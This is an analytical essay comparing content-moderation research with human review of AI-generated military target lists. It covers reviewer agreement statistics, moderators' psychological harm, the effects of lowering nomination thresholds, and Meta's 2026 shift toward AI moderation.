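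An army will probably record fewer mistakes after strikes than a platform would find among the same number of decisions, because there are no appeals and few visits to the site. The known mistakes will mostly be conspicuous ones, like the strike on the school in Minab, so officers trained on them will get little practice at spotting a wrongly identified man.

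## Consistency between reviewers

Consistency is how often two reviewers decide the same item the same way, ideally with neither knowing the other's answer. An accuracy score instead compares a reviewer's decisions with an auditor's. On a platform, users get angry when their post comes down and a similar one stays up. In target review, low consistency would mean that whether the army attacks a man depends on which reviewer is on shift.

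High consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two officers who approve every name on a list will always agree, but they will never catch a mistake. Consistency doesn't guarantee fairness either. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) reports that Facebook used to ban posts containing the Arabic word for "martyr". Any two moderators could apply such a rule identically, but it would never affect people who write only in English.

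### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same answer. It is misleading when reviewers approve nearly everything, because they will then often agree by chance. If two officers each approve 90 percent of nominations and agree on 85 percent, their agreement is only 3 percentage points higher than the 82 percent expected if they had decided independently.

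| | Second officer approves | Second officer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer approves | 825 | 75 | 900 |
| First officer rejects | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If both had picked their 900 approvals at random, without opening a file, they would both have approved about 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) and both rejected 1 percent. Chance alone therefore gives 82 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers cover:

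kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa of 0.17 is so poor because, in the table, the second officer approves 75 of the 100 nominations that the first rejects. If each officer had approved half of the nominations, the same 85 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

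This happens with real data too. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets, with three people judging each. They also marked scams in 300,000 of the tweets. Raw agreement about scams was above 97 percent, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more people, averaged only 0.25 across the eight languages. Raw agreement was high because scams are rare and it takes no skill to agree that an ordinary tweet isn't one. If scams made up a few percent of tweets, a second annotator would have agreed with a first annotator's scam label only about a quarter of the time.

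### How often trained people agree

In the same study's main task, annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, using Twitter's written policy. Kappa was 0.50, usually considered moderate, and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Carelessness is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because the researchers hid test items in each batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if an annotator missed one.

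Reddit's volunteer moderators are about as consistent. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) found only two earlier studies in which moderators had judged the same comments. The moderators disagreed with each other on 23 percent of comments in one and 13 percent in the other. Their answers differed more often from what had actually happened to the comments on Reddit, on 28 and 26 percent of comments.

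In a much larger study, *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined Reddit's own records of 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 communities, most of them political or controversial. They found that about one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators, who could include bots, took opposite actions on the same item. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because most decisions are never reviewed by a second moderator. One moderator told Koshy and colleagues that the rest of the team rarely knows about a decision.

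Trolling made up almost 10 percent of disputed cases but only 5 percent of undisputed ones, presumably because moderators have to guess what the user intended. Spam and formatting violations were more common among undisputed cases. Human moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served 51 days longer than that colleague on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced people correcting novices, but the records don't show who was right. Junior moderators may just be reluctant to overrule their seniors, and that reluctance would presumably be stronger in an army.

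Studies of Bluesky, a smaller social network, found the same difference between clear and unclear material. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), the platform's moderation service and two of the researchers judged whether posts were rude. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators agreed on every post in a set of safe posts, and elsewhere they disagreed mostly about rudeness, intolerance or threats. They discussed 31 disagreements from a random sample and settled 21, so some of the inconsistency came from guidelines they could clarify.

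*Beyond the Flag* (2026) reports the highest agreement. Three psychiatrists used a written rubric to rate the suicide risk in posts on a four-level scale, and their ratings never differed by more than one level. But the comparison covered only 20 posts, and the version of kappa used counts a one-level difference as mostly agreement.

| Task | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tweet hateful, offensive or neutral? (Tonneau and colleagues) | Trained native speakers | Kappa 0.50 |
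| Is a tweet a scam? (Tonneau and colleagues) | Trained native speakers | Raw, above 97%; average kappa 0.25 |
| Should a Reddit comment stay up? (two studies cited by Koshy and colleagues) | Moderators | Raw, 77% (kappa 0.46) and 87% |
| Is a Bluesky post rude? (*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*) | Moderation service and two researchers | Raw, 83–92% |
| How high is the suicide risk? (*Beyond the Flag*) | Psychiatrists | Weighted kappa 0.94–0.96 |

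### Rules that remove discretion

In its early days, Facebook gave moderators a single page of prohibitions and told them to take down anything that made them uncomfortable. Dave Willner, its first head of content policy, told Vice's *The Impossible Job* that the company had tested letting moderators use their own judgment. When it compared answers that two moderators had given independently, he said, "they don't agree with each other a lot".

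Facebook responded by giving moderators a checklist of narrower questions instead of asking them whether a post was hateful. The answers determined whether to remove the post. In 2018 Facebook said that, in theory, two people reviewing the same posts would always make the same decision. It acknowledged that judgments can vary when its policies aren't prescriptive enough, and said it was always trying to clarify them.

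People can interpret the same written rules differently. Magdy and colleagues collected 448 Arabic posts that users said Facebook had deleted, and had ten Arab crowd workers judge each one. The workers decided whether the post broke Facebook's published standards and, separately, whether they personally thought it should be removed.

About 60 percent of the people who judged the posts thought they broke none of Facebook's standards, although Facebook had apparently deleted every one, and 71 percent personally saw no need for moderation. Users had chosen which posts to submit, so the sample probably contains an unusual number of bad removals. Even so, the result suggests that two groups can read the same rules differently.

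Precise rules also produce strange results. Facebook once removed attacks on "women" but allowed attacks on "women drivers", because drivers were not a protected group. Two well-trained moderators would have agreed about every such post, but most users would have found the distinction absurd. Facebook eventually changed the rule. Such changes add up. Vice found that the company had changed its training material on hate speech more than 20 times in five months. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, said each added exception might lead to more errors. That is plausible, since the moderators in India had reduced their guidelines to short lists they could remember.

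### Second and third opinions

Having several people vote can also make decisions more consistent. Reviewing everything this way would take a lot of moderators' time, so Koshy and colleagues built Venire, a tool that predicts how each moderator on a Reddit team would vote and recommends a panel for contentious cases. Moderators can't see how others voted until they have voted.

The researchers simulated panels using comments that several people had already labelled. A second person reviewed each selected case, and a third broke any tie. They measured consistency as how often the result matched the majority label from everyone who had labelled the comment. On a large set of comments rated for toxicity, sending about 30 percent of cases to a panel worked almost as well as sending all of them. On a smaller and more realistic set, in which crowd workers applied one community's rule against rudeness,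 about 60 percent of cases had to go to a panel to work almost as well.

In the simulation, sending a case for further review improved consistency most when the first reviewer's decision differed from the predicted majority. Sending the most divisive cases helped little, because a second opinion on an evenly split question is nearly random. Six moderators who tried the tool mostly used it this way, starting a panel when the prediction contradicted their own view.

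For target review, a majority vote could let through more wrong nominations than a single reviewer would. The table shows the results for 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. It assumes that three officers make unrelated mistakes and that each, like the reviewer in the first section, catches 40 percent of wrong nominations and rejects 5 percent of correct ones.

| Who decides | Wrong nominations approved | Correct nominations rejected |
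|---|---|---|
| One officer | 60 | 45 |
| Majority of three | 65 | 7 |
| Three officers, any of whom can block | 22 | 128 |

When each officer misses most of the wrong nominations, a majority vote misses even more. The vote would make decisions more consistent and approve nearly all the correct nominations that a single officer would have rejected, but slightly more people would die by mistake. Letting any officer block a strike would stop 38 more wrong nominations than relying on a single officer, but would also reject 83 more correct ones. That is worthwhile if a mistaken attack is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a missed target.

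### Whether the target is male, and whether the harm is excessive

The Israeli officer B. described checking whether the target was a man. Two officers who listen to the same voice will nearly always agree on this, but the answer is weak evidence of whether the target belongs to an armed group. If all militants are men and half the population is male, learning that a randomly chosen person is male only doubles the odds that he is a militant. If the software's list already consists almost entirely of men, learning that a target is male barely changes the odds.

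The legal question is also much narrower than the check. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that civilians are protected from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. An officer can't tell from a man's voice whether he is doing so.

Proportionality, the test of whether civilian harm would be excessive, is hard to reduce to a checklist because no accepted formula converts military advantage into a number of civilian deaths. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested how far people agree about it. The participants were 289 academics in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would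 be legitimate.

Unlike the public, the academics and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on an answer. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said that "nobody can actually say what this number should be", referring to the right exchange rate between military value and civilian lives.

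Real commanders have lawyers, colleagues and far more information than a written scenario contains. Critics of another survey on proportionality objected that its scenarios lacked context, as its author recounts in Just Security's *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*. More context might bring officers closer to agreement or give them more to disagree about. A board that discusses each strike will produce one answer, but the study gives no reason to think a second board would reach the same one.

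In response to this result, Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute proposes concentrating on the process before an attack and the investigation afterward. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, questions whether experts can offer practical guidance and turns instead to virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character.

Armies can also set a numerical limit on expected civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the "non-combatant casualty value", a concept from American military practice that sets a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. The limits of 15 or 20 deaths that Israeli officers described would have a similar effect. Two officers who expect 12 civilian deaths will both conclude that a strike is within a limit of 20, whether the target is a senior commander or a guard. The limit makes their decisions consistent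 by leaving out the difference between those targets, which the law requires them to consider. It doesn't make their decisions consistent if one officer expects 12 deaths and the other expects 25.

### How consistent target review will probably be

No armed force has published how often two of its officers agree about the same nomination. Two officers will probably agree almost every time on whether a name matches, whether the target is male and whether the file lists two sources. When they have to infer membership of an armed group from mixed evidence, a kappa of around 0.5, similar to that for hate speech, seems a reasonable guess. Agreement could be higher, because membership is partly a question of fact that better intelligence can settle, or lower if officers have only seconds to decide or nobody has told them whether a policeman employed by Hamas counts as a member.

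Raw agreement will be high whether or not officers catch most wrong nominations. If 90 percent of a list were correct, and two officers each caught 40 percent of the wrong nominations and rejected 5 percent of the correct ones, they would agree on 87 percent of the list, assuming their mistakes were unrelated. If both caught 80 percent of the wrong nominations, they would agree on 88 percent. Kappa would rise from 0.14 to 0.46, so it distinguishes the two pairs much better than raw agreement does.

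If an army presses its officers to be more consistent, they will probably agree more often, because they can apply simple checks instead of weighing evidence. If agreement rises suddenly, someone should therefore find out which questions the officers have stopped asking. It would be more useful to mix nominations that one officer rejected into a second officer's queue, unmarked, and count how many the second officer also rejects. Where the two disagree, someone senior can examine the file and decide whether one of them made a mistake or the army never defined the criterion clearly.

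## Psychological harm to reviewers and its effect on their decisions

Two officers may judge the same nomination differently, and an officer's own judgment may change after a year in the job. Moderators spend their shifts looking at violence, abuse and hatred, and many say the work has made them ill. If the work also changes how they decide, an army should expect some change in how its officers decide which targets to approve. There is fairly good evidence that moderators are unusually distressed, but very little on whether distress affects their decisions.

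### Five kinds of harm

News reports tend to call all of this trauma. The conditions have different causes, though, and they could push decisions in different directions.

| Condition | What it is | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | Intrusive memories, avoidance, low mood and constant alertness after a traumatic event | Does a particular event or image keep coming back uninvited? |
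| Secondary trauma | Similar symptoms, or lasting fear and distrust, from exposure to other people's suffering | Did the terrible thing happen to somebody else? |
| Burnout | Exhaustion and cynicism about a job | Would the same workload cause it if every item were harmless? |
| Numbing | Weaker emotional reactions after repeated exposure | Does the hundredth killing upset the person less than the first? |
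| Moral injury | Lasting guilt, shame or anger about taking part in something the person believes is wrong | Is the person troubled by what they did or allowed, more than by what they saw? |

One person can have several of these at once. Numbing can be a symptom of PTSD, and secondary trauma and PTSD also overlap. Since 2013 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has listed repeated or extreme exposure to the details of other people's trauma as a possible cause of PTSD. Pictures and video count only if the person sees them for work, so a moderator who watches a beheading on the job may qualify.

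Moderators and targeting officers differ most in moral injury, because moderators mostly see harm that other people have done, while officers authorise harm themselves.

### Surveys of moderators

The survey with the best sample, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025), has answers from 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at a single international firm that serves the entertainment industry. On a standard ten-question scale of psychological distress, 24.4 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe range. A third scored at or above the level associated with clinical depression.

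The response rate was 80 percent. If none of the 40 or so people who didn't reply were distressed, the rate of distress for the whole company would be about 20 percent, and if all of them were, it would be about 40 percent.

Earlier surveys had found more distress, with 34.6 percent of respondents in the moderate-to-severe range. They recruited anonymously online, so nobody knows how many people saw the link, and moderators harmed by the job may have been more likely to respond. That could explain the higher figure, but so could time in the job, which averaged more than four years in those surveys and less than two at the company.

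Distress was higher among moderators who saw distressing content more often. Those at the company who saw it every day scored almost 5 points higher, on a scale that runs to 40, than those who saw it less than once a month. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, one of the earlier surveys, found a similar pattern. But moderators reported how often they saw content that they found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more of the queue distressing.

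Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, used questionnaires for specific illnesses. They recruited 166 moderators through contractors, targeting workers in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Of the 166, 25.9 percent scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD, and nearly half scored above the cutoff for depression. In general populations, at most 8.4 percent of people have PTSD in a given year. Among the 90 moderators who reported a qualifying trauma, 47.8 percent scored above the PTSD cutoff.

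The same researchers also studied 19 moderators around Seattle and compared them with 26 people in technical support and data labelling. Five of the 19 moderators had probable PTSD according to the questionnaire, but only one did when trained interviewers assessed them. The sample is too small to correct the international figure, but the difference is a good reason not to treat that questionnaire result as a diagnosis of PTSD in a quarter of moderators.

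The interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the comparison group's. Much of that gap comes from the method, because the interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had, at least through their work, but only one of the 26 people in the comparison group had, so the other 25 automatically scored zero. The result for mood disorders doesn't have this problem. Three of the moderators had a mood disorder at the time, and nobody in the comparison group did. Problem drinking was less common among the moderators, at 10.5 percent compared with 38.5 percent of the comparison group.

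None of these surveys measured people before they took the job, so some of the distress may have been there already. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies and little agreement about what they should measure. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that moderators are more distressed than most people and that a minority are seriously ill.

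### Court cases and clinical reports

In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a doctor in Nairobi had assessed 144 of the 185 people who were suing Meta and a contractor in Kenya for which they had moderated Facebook. The doctor diagnosed PTSD in all 144. In 81 percent of them, the symptoms were severe or extremely severe, mostly a year or more after they had left the job.

A doctor's diagnosis is better evidence about an individual than a questionnaire. But people who join a lawsuit over psychological injury are likely to be among the worst affected, and these people volunteered for the assessment. The Kenyan reports show that many people can develop severe and lasting illness after doing this work, but we can't use them to estimate what share of moderators become ill.

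The American settlement is even weaker evidence about rates of psychological harm. Facebook agreed in May 2020 to pay $52 million to current and former moderators, as Newton reported for The Verge. The settlement covered 11,250 people, or about $4,600 each before legal fees. Everyone was to get at least $1,000, even without a diagnosis, and those with one could claim more. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing.

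Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court ruling that a moderator's illness was due to the job. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), a medical journal article by doctors at a Barcelona hospital, describes a moderator with PTSD. This careful report helps show what the illness looks like, but a single case can't be used to estimate how common it is.

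### Images, targets and secrecy

Some of the harm would probably remain even if reviewers no longer saw disturbing images. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the European Union's workplace safety agency, notes that many workers report impossible targets, wage deductions and extensive surveillance, with no psychological support. TikTok's moderators in London, who competed for a bonus, described similar pressure. Any of these conditions, or the fear of losing the job to software, could cause burnout even in people who review only spam.

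Gauthier and colleagues tried to separate these influences. The hours a day that moderators spent on distressing material did not predict their symptoms of PTSD or depression. A workplace culture that neglected wellbeing was associated with more depression in both the international and the American group. The material may still be harmful. Most of these moderators spent four hours a day or less on it, perhaps because employers had capped their exposure, so the study could not show what eight hours would do.

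Half of the moderators at Spence and DeMarco's company saw something distressing at least once a week. Even so, half of those who had moved to moderation from customer support said that the move had improved their wellbeing. Dealing with angry customers can apparently be worse than moderating hate speech.

Secrecy may also harm reviewers. In the international group, people who had told fewer others about their job had more severe symptoms. Talking about the job may ease symptoms, or people with worse symptoms may withdraw from others. Moderators who doubted that the company's counsellors would keep what they said confidential were also more distressed. Officers who select targets can say far less about their work than moderators can, and those who fear losing a security clearance have a strong reason to avoid counselling. If secrecy does cause harm, it should cause more in target review than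 in content moderation.

### Whether distress changes decisions

The surveys measured how moderators felt but not how well they decided. Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) could have examined both in *Awe Versus Aww*. They asked 387 online workers, nearly all with moderating experience, to judge hundreds of offensive posts, and then measured their stress. But they reported no results on the quality of the decisions.

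In their study, people who had moderated for more than two years were more stressed and more distressed afterward than those with less experience, although the differences were small (for distress, 1.85 against 1.63 on a five-point scale). If long service simply numbed people, the experienced moderators should have been less stressed and distressed. Looking at pictures of baby animals or landscapes during breaks made them feel worse. OSHwiki nevertheless lists desensitisation and detachment among the risks of the work, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes desensitisation among moderators as a way of adapting to it. Moderators could be both desensitised and distressed, since somebody can stop reacting to each picture and still feel dreadful at the end of the day.

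The closest thing to evidence on reviewers' decisions comes from trials that made the material easier to look at. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) had working moderators at Google review normal images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. Grey images improved the positive feelings of 76 moderators without making them miss the most violent material. Blurred images irritated another 37. Neither change reduced negative feelings. The moderators knew what the normal images looked like, so the grey ones may have helped partly because people expected them to.

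In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020), online workers classified images as sexual, violent or safe. A fixed medium blur cut their accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one by about 27. When workers could clear part of a strongly blurred image by moving the mouse over it, their accuracy was the same as with no blur. In this group, 18 percent said such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40 percent of those who saw the images unblurred.

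This result is useful for designers, and it hints at how exhaustion relates to decisions, since people who felt less exhausted were no more accurate. But the task took about 14 minutes, which is too short for participants to develop PTSD or become numb.

A larger and more careful pair of experiments found no benefit from making images grey or blurred. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to view normal, grey or blurred images. Anxiety, mood and intrusive memories afterward were about the same in all three groups. In the second experiment, 365 people chose the format themselves, and 70 percent chose normal images, about half of them because they wanted to judge accurately. Most of those who chose grey or blurred images believed it had softened the experience, but their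 anxiety rose just as much.

Accuracy was also the same in every group. In the first experiment, each group recognised between 13.4 and 13.6 of the 14 clearest violations on average. But the researchers had chosen pictures that people could still identify when blurred, and had excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong, so a large difference could hardly have appeared. The result is weak evidence that a light blur does not harm decisions.

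In all the image trials, blurring a picture hides evidence as well as making it less upsetting, so if decisions get worse, nobody can tell which change was responsible. A proper test would change how upset reviewers are without changing the evidence they see. McDonough, in *No evidence of protection*, tried something close to this by asking people to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. This did not change their anxiety or mood, so the study could not have shown how reducing anxiety affects decisions.

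In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people moderate 100 text comments. Some people read versions that hid the target of the abuse or replaced insults with milder words. They felt no better and no less tired than the others. They were right about as often, between 75 and 80 percent of the time, and the groups that read paraphrased insults caught slightly more of the hateful comments. But they rated the hatred as less severe.

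That may not matter for a moderator who only has to remove a comment or leave it up, but an officer weighing civilian harm has to judge how bad something is, often from a number in a file. If milder wording makes abuse seem less serious, "12 civilians expected" may make twelve deaths seem less serious than a video of the house would. Nobody appears to have tested this on officers, and moderating comments is very different from approving an air strike, but this worry is more specific than the general one that screens make killing easy.

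### Drone crews

Drone crews are the best-studied group of people who watch a target on a screen and take part in killing it. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,084 of them and found that 4.3 percent had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. This was lower than the 10 to 18 percent reported among troops returning from deployment, but higher than the rate of under 1 percent in the operators' own medical records.

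Otto and Webber (2013) used such records to compare 709 American drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had higher rates of mental health diagnoses and counselling, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age, deployments, length of service and earlier problems. Pilots in both groups risk being grounded if they report a psychological problem, so both rates are probably too low. The comparison still suggests that distance from the battlefield neither fully protects pilots nor harms them in some special way.

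The 4.3 percent of operators and the 26 percent of moderators aren't directly comparable, because the surveys used different questionnaires. The Air Force also selects and screens its crews, while contractors often hire moderators quickly and on low pay. Operators may have concealed symptoms from an employer that could end their careers. And PTSD questionnaires would miss much of the moral injury that one might expect in people who had helped to kill somebody.

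Drone crews are also an imperfect comparison for Lavender, because the Israeli officer who approved junior suspects after listening to a voice saw very little of them. A drone crew may follow one man for days, see him with his children, and then see the result of the strike. Imagery analysts, who study the video without flying the aircraft, may see as much.

### Distress or detachment

B., the officer who described the 20-second check, told +972 Magazine that everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October. He said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

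The officer was explaining why he trusted the software more than a grieving soldier, and his remark supports two different predictions. A machine that keeps grief and anger out of target selection could lead to better decisions if distress is the main danger, but if the main danger is detachment, it makes it easier to approve a death without thinking. One sentence from one officer can't show which happened, because "easier" might mean that he felt less pain, that he felt less responsible, or only that the work went faster.

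B.'s distress also had a different source from a moderator's. Moderators become upset by what they review, and may respond by looking away from the worst items. Officers who have lost friends are already distressed when they start reviewing, and their anger at the enemy seems more likely to make them approve targets. Moderation research has almost no findings on that kind of distress, because moderators are seldom at war with the people whose posts they review.

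An army could tell distress caused by the work from detachment by comparing how its officers treat upsetting and unemotional files.

| Measure | If distress dominates | If detachment dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Lower on upsetting files than on plain ones | Similar on both, and falling over the months |
| Handling time | Unusually short or long on upsetting files | Shorter on all files |
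| Expected civilian deaths | Affect decisions strongly, perhaps erratically | Affect decisions less and less |
| After a period of leave | Decisions partly recover | Little change, if the habit has set in |

Handling time alone can't distinguish detachment from distress, since a numb officer and one who can't bear to look may both decide in seconds. The most useful test would plant the same wrong nomination in two forms, one with an ordinary photograph and one with an upsetting photograph that adds no evidence. Suppose officers see 100 of each and catch 60 of the plain ones but only 40 of the upsetting ones. The 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so it would be fairly good evidence that distress was affecting their judgment. If they caught 40 of each, distress would probably not be the explanation. Detachment could be, but so could a lack of time or instructions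 to check only the target's sex.

The army would have to follow the same officers over time, because if the most troubled ask for a transfer, those who remain will look more detached on average even though none of them has changed. Surveys of current moderators have a similar problem, but they understate the harm because they leave out people who became too ill to work.

Detachment seems more likely than distress among officers who review names and scores, as in the Lavender accounts, because the work contains little that would shock them. Distress should be more common among officers who watch video before and after a strike, and moral injury may come later, when an officer learns who was in the house. This is a guess based on the nature of the work, and the moderation studies don't establish that detachment or distress changes decisions.

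The remedies may also conflict, because hiding the images would spare officers some distress but could make them more detached and would remove evidence they need. The mouse-over blur that Das and colleagues tested is a reasonable compromise for a moderator, who can uncover as much of a picture as the decision requires. An officer with a similar tool would need enough time to use it, and a rule against anyone approving the strike before certain evidence has been viewed, such as the latest image of the building and anyone seen entering it.

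## Setting the threshold and replacing the reviewer with AI

An officer with good tools and enough time may judge each nomination well, but somebody else chooses the threshold, which determines how many nominations arrive and largely determines what share of them are wrong. That person can therefore affect the number of mistaken attacks more than any reviewer can.

### What happens when the threshold drops

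Suppose software nominates 1,000 people a week, of whom 100 are wrong. The officers have 100 hours for review, or six minutes per nomination. They catch 40 percent of the wrong nominations and reject 5 percent of the correct ones. Their commander then lowers the threshold to get more targets, and the queue doubles. The added people have lower scores, and 400 of the new thousand are wrong. (All of these numbers are invented.)

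| | Old threshold | Lower threshold, equally good review | Lower threshold, hasty review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong nominations | 100 (10%) | 500 (25%) | 500 (25%) |
| Time for each | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Catch rate | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong approvals | 60 | 300 | 400 |
| Correct approvals | 855 | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| Approval rate | 91.5% | 86.3% | 91.3% |

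Even if the officers work as well in three minutes as in six, wrong approvals rise from 60 to 300. To keep them at 60, the officers would have to catch 88 percent of the wrong nominations in half the time. Under the old threshold, doubling the catch rate to 80 percent would have prevented only 40 wrong approvals, while the commander's decision adds at least 240.

If haste halves the catch rate, the approval rate is almost the same as before the change, so a commander who watched only that rate would see nothing unusual.

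The lower threshold also produces 570 more correct approvals, but 30 percent of the extra approvals are mistakes, even when the review is equally good. The error rate for the whole list is 17 percent, which makes the change look better than it is.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that wrong removals increase when the company removes more content, even if the share of correct removals stays the same. Meta estimates that share separately for each type of violation before adding up the mistakes, because its hundreds of millions of spam removals would otherwise hide what was happening with the far fewer removals for violence and incitement. An army could likewise make a separate estimate for the names that a lower threshold adds.

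In 2025 Meta changed its policies to remove less content. Wrongful removals fell by half, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, and total removals in some categories fell by as much as 50 percent. If Meta had halved every kind of removal, its mistakes would have halved too, without any reviewer becoming more accurate. The change probably did some harm, since TechRound notes that bullying rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of the content people viewed on Facebook to 0.07–0.08 percent.

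A platform can also set a second threshold and skip review for posts that score below it. TechRound reports that Meta's language models remove posts from the review queue when they classify them as harmless with very high confidence. This gives reviewers more time for the rest. An army could likewise drop its weakest nominations before review, but it would miss some real targets.

### Good at ranking, poor at deciding

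The hate speech study by Tonneau and colleagues shows why a score can be useful for choosing what to review and still be a bad basis for a decision. Its 540,000 labelled tweets came from a snapshot of all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Five months later, about 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online, and those that called for violence were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest.

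The researchers first tested software without human review to find out whether the technology was to blame. They used the best available classifier for each language and GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI. Every threshold they tried on the classifiers either flagged many acceptable tweets or missed much of the hate. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged far more that were not hateful. Many of the classifiers' highest scores went to tweets that were merely rude or that quoted hatred without endorsing it.

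The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent of scores. Only 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful, so a million tweets would include about 2,900 hateful ones. Roughly 1,450 of those would be among the 32,000 tweets with the highest scores. A moderator reading those 32,000 tweets would find hateful ones about 16 times as often as in a random sample. Software that deleted all 32,000 would remove about 21 acceptable tweets for every hateful one.

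Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a review queue. Software ranked the tweets by a combination of their hate score and the number of likes, replies and shares they had received in their first ten minutes. Moderators started at the top and got as far as their numbers allowed:

share reviewed = (moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day) / (reviewers per tweet × tweets per day)

The simulation assumed that each moderator reviewed 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators reviewed each tweet independently, so 300 moderators could cover 80,000 tweets a day. With the staffing that Twitter's successor, X, reported in 2023, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5 percent of exposure to hateful tweets across six languages. It would have prevented almost none for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

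Preventing 80 percent of exposure to hate in all eight languages studied would require about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9 percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With one reviewer per tweet, both figures would fall to a third. The researchers conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their resources rather than because of technical limits.

They also argue that software should choose what people review and people should make the decisions. They write that moderation without human review "leaves more hate online while removing more legitimate speech". Their results support this for the software they tested, but they did not test human decisions in the same way. In their simulation, they assumed that moderators removed every hateful tweet they reviewed, and did not count acceptable tweets that moderators might remove by mistake. If moderators missed a fifth of the hateful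 tweets they saw, the 24.5 percent would fall to about 20.

People also supplied the correct answers for the test, so software could at best match them. The instructions for GPT-5.1 defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, which may have led it to flag tweets that the human annotators considered acceptable. A platform's own models, trained on its past decisions and able to see who is talking to whom, could do considerably better.

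Lavender's reported scores also ranked people. If the software was right about 90 percent of the people in the army's sample, it was far more accurate near the top of its list than the hate speech classifiers were, which is a good reason not to apply the classifiers' error rates to Lavender.

An army could also borrow the ranking method. It could multiply the chance that a nomination is wrong by the number of people a strike would probably kill, and have its officers spend the most time on nominations where the result is highest.

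### Meta and TikTok in 2026

While Tonneau and colleagues argued for human decisions, the largest platforms were reducing them. In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) described a move to new language models "over the next few years", with less human review where automation was easy. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the company was preparing to cut back on outside moderation contractors.

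According to heise online's summary of the Financial Times report, language models have already replaced half of the human review requests, and Meta plans for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, another summary of the same report, gives a figure above 90 percent for those types. The savings reportedly amount to billions of dollars, although Meta denies that money is the reason for the change.

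Meta says that in its tests, the models made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. It claims much larger gains in some areas. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and handle other high-risk cases.

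Employees described the results very differently to the Guardian, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said that the AI often removes harmless posts, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. Insiders quoted by the Financial Times also complained of too little oversight and poor performance measures. Meta rejects these criticisms.

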